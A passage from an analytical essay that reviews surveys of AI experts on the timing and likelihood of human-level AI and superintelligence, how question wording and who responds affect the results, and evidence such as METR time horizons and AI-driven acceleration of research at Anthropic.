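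Grace and colleagues also asked about the intelligence explosion. They showed about 300 of the 2023 respondents an argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, its improvements would speed up further improvements, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was that the argument had an "about even chance" (41% to 60%) of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

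This stability is striking because the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The arrival of ChatGPT seems to have changed when researchers expected human-level AI, but hardly changed what they expected to follow it. Perhaps they had learned about the pace of progress but not about whether machines could improve themselves, since no AI system at the time was doing much AI research.

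### How many say "never"?

The highest figure for "never" comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years since the workshop where the field got its name. The audience included all the surviving participants of that workshop. In a poll, 123 audience members voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of these, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

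This doesn't mean that 41% of AI researchers in 2006 held the never view, because a machine could outperform everyone at science, law and medicine without simulating every aspect of a human mind. The organisers also asked when we would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought. For the brain's basic operations, 21% said never, and for its overall architecture, 14% did. So the share who said never depended heavily on what machines were supposed to copy.

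Müller and Bostrom asked about performance instead, and "never" became much rarer. Their respondents could tick the "never" box separately for each level of confidence:

| Chance of HLMI | People who said it would never be this high | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% |

Someone in the last row, who ticked "never" for a 90% chance, might still have thought HLMI had an 85% chance of existing eventually. Only the two people in the first row thought HLMI had less than a 10% chance of ever existing. The seven in the second row thought it had less than a 50% chance. Müller and Bostrom left all these answers out when they calculated the median dates, so the median date for a 90% chance is earlier than it would be if they had counted the 28 people in the last row.

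When the survey asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", more than four times the share who thought HLMI would probably never exist. The two results are hard to reconcile. Some respondents may have misread the option or thought that HLMI would come from something other than a research method.

The later surveys give less information about the never view. The curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers always rise towards 100%, so someone who firmly believes HLMI will never arrive is counted in their average as expecting it very late. In LEAP, the median expert left a 20% chance that most panelists would *not* agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 and the chance that the panel can't agree whether it has arrived, so the chance these experts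 give to "never" must be lower.

In a well-known 2025 result, 76% of the 475 people surveyed for an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence panel report on the future of AI research thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is weaker evidence for the never view than it may seem, because the question covered only current approaches and didn't let respondents say whether another method would work.

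All of this concerns human-level AI. The share who think *superintelligence* will never arrive could be larger, because some people might expect machines to match humans but never greatly surpass them. On average, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 62% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. The other 38% covers both a longer wait and no superintelligence at all, and the survey does not distinguish between them.

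### How many expect little effect?

The small-effect view is the hardest to count, since most surveys of AI experts concern when AI will reach some ability or whether the result will be good. Müller and Bostrom asked what the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity would be in the long run, and respondents gave "more or less neutral" an average probability of 17%. But a technology with large effects might also count as neutral overall, for example if it cured every disease and started a terrible war.

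The questions about danger have the same problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median researcher in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar outcome, however the survey worded the question. That leaves up to 95% for other outcomes, including a world that AI barely changes. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. Those researchers presumably think these systems matter, but they might be worried about fake videos or lost jobs rather than superintelligence.

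AI Impacts came closer to testing the small-effect view when it asked whether global technological progress would become dramatically faster after HLMI. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the median answer was a 20% chance within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30 years. That leaves a 20% chance of no dramatic acceleration within 30 years. Someone like Narayanan or Kapoor might reply that hospitals and factories could still take decades to adopt new inventions, which the question didn't cover.

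LEAP has the most direct evidence. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at Level 7 (the "technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to divide 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040. The bottom row of the table is 100% minus the other three rows.

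| Level | Technology of the | Example | Experts' average | Superforecasters' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Epoch | Rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Decade, or less | Credit cards | About 30% | About 34.5% |

So on average the experts gave about a 30% chance that AI's effect by 2040 would be no larger than that of credit cards, or at least closer to that than to electricity's. This is a reasonable rough measure of support for the small-effect view, but it does not mean that 30% of experts hold it. The average would be 30% if every expert gave a small effect a 30% chance, but also if three in ten were certain of a small effect and the other seven ruled it out.

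The level each panelist thought most likely brings us a little closer to a count of people. Among experts who had also answered the question in 2025, 53% chose Level 8. The other 47% chose a higher or lower level, so fewer than half of these experts thought a small effect by 2040 was most likely. The real share is probably well below 47%, because some of that group must have chosen Levels 9 and 10.

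Whether Level 8 should also count as a small effect is debatable. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and if AI that matches electricity counts as "normal technology", the experts gave the small-effect view about 65%. But AI that became as important as electricity by 2040, less than twenty years after ChatGPT, would have spread much faster than electricity did, and people who hold the small-effect view usually think this won't happen. Neither figure is exact, because 30% fits people who think AI's effects will be minor, and 65% also includes people who think they will be large but familiar.

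LEAP's question also covers only 2040, and the panel's answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. Most of the futures these experts were imagining therefore contain no AGI, let alone superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 and an enormous effect soon afterwards could reasonably put most of their probability on Level 7 for 2040. The strongest form of the small-effect view is about what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived, which LEAP's question doesn't measure separately.

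The experts also put 35% on Levels 9 and 10 by 2040, more than the 20% chance of AGI by then. The comparison is loose because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that some panelists think AI could change society as much as agriculture did without first matching skilled professionals at nearly all their non-physical work.

The table lists the main surveys in order of when they took place.

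| Date | Who answered | Question | Result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie's 67 computer scientists | Years until adult human-level intelligence | 17% chose 20 years, 19% chose 50, 25% chose more | Timing |
| 2006 | 123 people at AI@50 | When machines will simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never | Arrival |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*) | When HLMI will exist, and whether superintelligence will follow within 30 years | Even chance by 2040; 75% for superintelligence; 4.1% thought HLMI would probably never exist | Arrival and timing |
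| 2016 | 352 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | When HLMI will be feasible | Even chance by 2061 | Timing |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Same | Even chance by 2060 | Timing |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Same, and whether the intelligence explosion argument is correct | Even chance by 2047; argument about as likely right as wrong | Timing and effect |
| 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of about 2054 | Timing |
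| 2025 | 475 people, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% unlikely or very unlikely | Method |
| 2026 | LEAP's experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Whether most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80%; median year 2050 if so | Arrival and timing |
| 2026 | Same | AI's effect on society by 2040 | 35% Level 8, 35% higher, about 30% lower | Effect |

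## How much do the survey results depend on wording and on who is asked?

Experts' forecasts can shift by decades when a question is worded slightly differently, and the people who answer a survey may hold different views from those who ignore it. This matters most for the claim that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2100, because experts' answers support that claim under only one of two wordings.

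### Every task or every occupation

In the same 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues got even-chance dates 69 years apart for two milestones. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), they asked when machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the answers gave an even chance by 2047. For the full automation of labor, they asked when all occupations would be "fully automatable" because machines could do each job better and at lower cost, and the answers gave an even chance by 2116. Both questions were about what was feasible, not what anyone would adopt.

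The two dates conflict. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and reassuring the family. If machines did all of these better and more cheaply, little of the job would be left. The gap between the dates has appeared in more than one survey, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the task and occupation questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Dwelling on hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations.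 Others may have predicted when firms would replace their staff, even though they were instructed to ignore deployment. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that the full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

The 2047 date also depends on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents three probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half three dates and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines these two results, about 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which format produces better forecasts.

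### Turning answers into a date

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how much the 2023 results depend on the statistical analysis. The raw answers already show the gap between tasks and occupations. Among respondents asked for a probability 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers. These curves have only two adjustable numbers, so they often can't pass through all three points a respondent supplied. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match every point exactly, the overall result hardly changed.

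How people's curves were combined made more difference. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski took the median. The choice matters when opinion is polarised, and he found that answers about occupations in 2080 and 2100 were extremely polarised, with one cluster near zero and another near 100%. If six experts out of ten give 2% and the other four give 95%, the average is 39% and the median is 2%. If two of the six then switch to 95%, the average rises to 58% and the median to 95%. Neither number describes what a typical expert thinks, and Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

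He also pooled the task and occupation answers, giving them equal weight.

| Question | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation for occupations gives 2110 instead of the published 2116. The strange date of 2843 arises because answers from people who expect full automation extremely late or never keep the average below 80% for centuries.

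Adamczewski combines the two dates because, he argues, readers otherwise pick the one they like. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, six gave only the task date, one gave both dates and the rest gave neither. He is right that this makes experts look more confident of early arrival than they are. But his combined date of 2073 isn't necessarily more accurate than 2047 or 2116. If many respondents misread the occupation question as being about adoption, half the weight in his figure comes from answers to a different question.

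His figures for the spread of opinion are more useful than any single date. With both questions combined, a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### One poll, two headlines

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) polled 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of achievement in the field, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the fellows received a single question about when "we will achieve" superintelligence, with Bostrom's definition quoted. Eighty replied.

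| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. This category included 92.5% of the replies, and he presented the poll as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to Müller and Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity or catastrophic. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and he was worried. He and Dafoe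 added that Etzioni's results would also have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Dafoe was a research associate at FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, so he was not neutral, but the objection is sound. Etzioni's published response did not address it.

"Inevitable" goes too far, though, because a fellow could tick a date or "never" without being certain. A fellow who gave superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 35% chance of arriving later and a 40% chance of never arriving would probably have ticked "never", despite thinking it more likely than not to arrive.

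The poll also doesn't show how many fellows expected superintelligence this century, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 3000. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* (2025) quotes one respondent's comment: "Centuries most likely. But not never." The share who expected it by 2100 could be anywhere from 7.5% to 75%.

It is still one of the few direct measurements of the view that *superintelligence* will never arrive. The 25% is far above the 4.1% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who thought HLMI would probably never exist. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in opinion, since superintelligence is harder to build than HLMI, and some may come from making respondents choose a single answer.

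### A share of votes is not a probability

A question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's report of LEAP's first results, caused a subtler problem. The question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The moderate scenario falls in between. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the institute first reported these predicted shares of the panel as the probabilities that experts gave to the scenarios.

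Two people with very different views can give the same answer when asked what share of a panel will call progress rapid. Suppose Carla is certain that progress will be moderate, but also certain that an easily impressed 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She answers 23%, although she gives rapid progress no chance. Dora thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The share she should expect, on average, is also 23%, so she gives the same answer as Carla.

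After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists *will say* that the rapid scenario fits best. That description is accurate, but the answers themselves are still flawed, because at least one panelist misread the question and gave his own probability. The scenarios also had no option for progress slower than "slow", so anyone who expected AI to stall had to count that as slow.

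The Forecasting Research Institute asked about votes so that the forecasts could be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. When the institute asked about AGI in 2026, it again asked about the panel's judgment, but this time it asked for a probability. The median answer of 80% is therefore the probability that most panelists will agree that AGI exists, not the probability that it will exist.

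### Who answers

Even well-worded questions can give misleading results if the people who reply are unrepresentative. In 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed researchers at 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15% of them. They kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and offered a $50 reward. They found no sign of a large bias, but couldn't learn the views of the 85% who didn't reply. Among those who did, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest. Years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference.

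Müller and Bostrom's survey shows how enthusiasm can affect a result. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, because 65% of them answered and only 22% of everyone else did. They were also the group most confident that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, so the overall figure of 75% partly reflects who chose to reply. A milder version of this bias may affect every survey of AI researchers, since people who think machine intelligence is achievable are more likely to work on it.

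Audiences at public events can be even less typical. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superintelligence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 audience members before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% after it. The median among the conference authors in Grace and colleagues' survey was 5%.

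Self-selection probably explains much of that tenfold difference, but not necessarily all of it. The Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal. Before the talk, people who had read little about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who had read a lot, so greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference.

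The general public differs from that audience. LEAP's public sample expected AI to reach 7.25 on the Technological Richter Scale by 2040, on average, while the experts expected 8.06. Profession seems to matter less than one might guess. In LEAP's first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference. That is about 8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

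### Which findings hold up

The most reliable findings are about how opinion has changed, because a bias that affects two rounds of the same survey equally cancels out when we compare them. Between 2022 and 2023, the even-chance date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Grace and colleagues had invited authors from more conferences the second time, but this probably doesn't explain the shift, because those from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. LEAP provides stronger evidence because it put the same question to the same people nine months apart, and the experts' average on the Richter scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Experts really have come to expect more from AI, and sooner, though that doesn't mean they are right.

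The finding that experts disagree widely also holds up, because the spread remains however the answers are pooled. So does the finding that only a minority think superintelligence will never arrive. Even in Etzioni's poll, which offered "never" as one of four simple choices, three-quarters of the fellows chose another answer.

No single forecast year for human-level AI holds across different wordings and groups of respondents. The claim that it will probably arrive before 2100 holds more widely. It is true of the task question in both formats and of LEAP's definition of AGI, but not of the occupation question.

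This problem also affects estimates for superintelligence. If we count from the task date of 2047, the 2023 answers imply at least a 30% chance of something like it by 2077. If we instead take the occupation date of 2116 as the better guide to when machines will match people, the same calculation gives at least 30% by 2146, and the answers no longer show that experts expect superintelligence this century.

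## Why do some experts expect superintelligence this century?

People who expect superintelligence by 2100 usually give one or more of three reasons. First, brains are physical things, so engineers should be able to match what they do and then improve on it, though we can't infer from this when that will happen. Second, AI has been improving at a fast and measurable rate, and if that continues it could surpass people well before the century ends. Third, AI has started to do AI research, which might speed up progress further. Most people who expect superintelligence within a few years rely heavily on the third reason.

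### From brains to machines

Good expected an intelligence explosion because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at all such activities would beat them at that one too. He didn't show how anyone would get the first such machine. Chalmers tried to fill that gap in 2010, and with his additions the argument has five premises:

1. Evolution, a physical process without foresight, produced human intelligence.
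2. If evolution could do this, engineers can too, either by copying the brain or in some other way.
3. Human intelligence is not the upper limit.
4. Engineers will reach the human level by a method they can extend, so that more work of the same kind produces a more capable machine.
5. Nothing stops them from extending it.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the premise about evolution. People who hold the never view mostly attack the step from evolution to engineering.

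The main reason to think that human intelligence isn't the upper limit is that the limits we know of come from the human body. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Neither limit applies to a data center. Chess programs also caught up with the best human players and then went far beyond them. But some problems have limits of their own, so there may not be much room above human ability in everything. No mind could forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year, for example, because tiny disturbances in the air grow too fast.

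The premise about extending the method is not obvious. Chalmers pointed out that people can already reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has a similar problem, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original, although it might run faster.

Language models look more promising, since developers have kept improving them by adding computing power, data and training. A model that learns only by imitating human writing might still stop improving near human level. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, reduces this risk in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and the model doesn't need a human example to copy. This method is much harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm.

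I think of this as a strong argument against "impossible" and a weak one for "this century".

 To get a date, we need to know how fast AI is improving.

### Extending the trend

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model might finish in five minutes, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

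Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page from a research group that tracks AI trends, explains the calculation. People do the tasks to establish how long each one takes, and each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

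where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of half an hour or less. So a model can have an impressive 50% horizon and still be unreliable at much shorter tasks.

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that this horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is 2,400 times as long as 50 minutes, so reaching it would take a little over 11 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in the autumn of 2031 if it doubled every seven months, or in late 2028 if it doubled every four.

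METR updated the measure in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months.

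The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But at four months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the forecast by only about five months. More seriously, the reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

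Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also reports strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

It is much less clear that the trend applies to work whose results are hard to check. METR's update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

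The writer Ramez Naam argues that the trend also overstates what AI can do in ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay the forecast by about five doublings, or less than two years at the four-month rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A slower doubling time would delay the forecast more as the tasks got longer.

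Even a perfect trend wouldn't tell us when superintelligence will arrive. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, used time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows what horizon this would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Superintelligence is even harder to place on the scale, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and some of the tasks that matter most may be ones no person can do.

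### AI that improves AI

The third argument is that progress will become faster than its present trend, because AI will increasingly do the research that improves AI. This would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement made the next one come sooner, even though the next one is harder to find.

In a simple model, computing power stays fixed and AI does all the research. The AI's research ability is the amount of research it can do in a month, and every doubling of the total effort so far gives r doublings of that ability. To double its ability once, the AI must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

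If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows. Ten doublings make research ability about a thousand times greater.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates. At r = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within the first 58 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. The important question is how far research ability would rise before then.

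When r is below 1, progress slows and there is no intelligence explosion. But at r = 0.7, AI that took over all research today would still become a thousand times better at it by about 2080, even with no additional chips. So someone can reject the intelligence explosion and still expect superintelligence this century. Self-improvement would contribute little by 2100 only if r were much lower. At r = 0.3, for example, the fourth doubling alone would take 128 years.

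But the model leaves out experiments, and AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and research labor matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI's ability multiplies the rate of research by only about 1.4, the square root of two. At r = 1.5, successive doublings then take 12, 13.5 and 15 months, so progress slows down instead of accelerating as it did before. An explosion would require r to be above 2.

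Estimates of r from the history of earlier software, such as chess engines and image recognition, fall on both sides of 1 and depend heavily on how researchers measure effort. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient every nine months while the total effort behind it doubles every 12. Then r is 12/9, or 1.33, which means an explosion. If the effort doubled every eight months instead, r would be 0.89 and there would be no explosion. Nobody has records good enough to show which of two such growth rates is right. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from research. An estimate based on human researchers also may not hold for AI.

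### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear criteria for success.

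Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

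METR's researchers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) and found no bottleneck holding progress back. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

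Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR saw that evidence and took no payment from Anthropic, so its judgment deserves some weight. Still, readers have to take the 80% figure, which matters most for self-improvement, largely on trust.

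Doubling the overall pace would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half the progress and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on both experiments and labor. If these matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labor would need to speed up perhaps ten times today.

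In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. She argues that if such gains keep compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The forecast for 2027

METR's findings strongly influenced the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days later, the project's forecasters all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The term means, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. The forecasters also put a 35–65% chance on "top-expert-dominating AI" by the end of 2027. Such AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes close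 to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

The forecasters took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This is about what one gets by attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about what to try | July or September 2027 |
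| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, several of the dates are too early. The speed-up also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

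The forecast's reliance on research taste is another weak point. Ten days after the forecast came out, METR reported that its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and designing a good evaluation takes research taste. One task is weak evidence, and METR tested public models, while Anthropic's researchers use stronger unreleased ones. But the result is a reason to doubt that taste is improving as steadily as the forecast assumes.

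### Objections to the forecast

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind about what they imply. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR studied only whether AI speeds up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will do this, but they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, because it might need data from fields where experience is slow to collect.

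Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, expects such limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated, because better AI would learn from much less data. His prediction depends on automated research discovering how to build such AI, which might happen. For the 2027 forecast to come true, the discovery would have to come within months.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that if Anthropic's experimental compute grew at twice its normal rate, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

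How much of the speed-up could be due to AI depends on which of METR's figures is right. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, dividing by 1.24 leaves a speed-up of about 1.5, which is still large. If 1.4 is closer to the truth, only about 1.13 is left. The cause matters because extra computing power costs money and doesn't compound by itself, whereas better AI researchers can produce still better AI researchers.

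Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers anywhere near ten times as fast. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

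This is a good reason to distrust the polls at Anthropic, but 1.3 probably underestimates AI's total contribution. OpenAI's researchers were comparing new models with an older one that was already useful, not with no AI. They also work at a different company, which may have automated less of its research.

Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis is broader, and he made it before any of this evidence existed. He argues that sustained acceleration would be so unusual that we should demand strong evidence before expecting it. Good ideas become harder to find, the slowest step in a process can hold back all the others, and machines need energy and materials. Large increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance.

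Ideas do get harder to find, but even a large increase in difficulty need not prevent an explosion. Computer chips are the standard example. By 2014, it took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of components on a chip roughly every two years. The number of researchers had therefore doubled about every ten years, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings in density. If density were research ability, r would be about 5, far above 1. Chips don't design themselves, though, so we can't infer much about the value of r for AI from this example.

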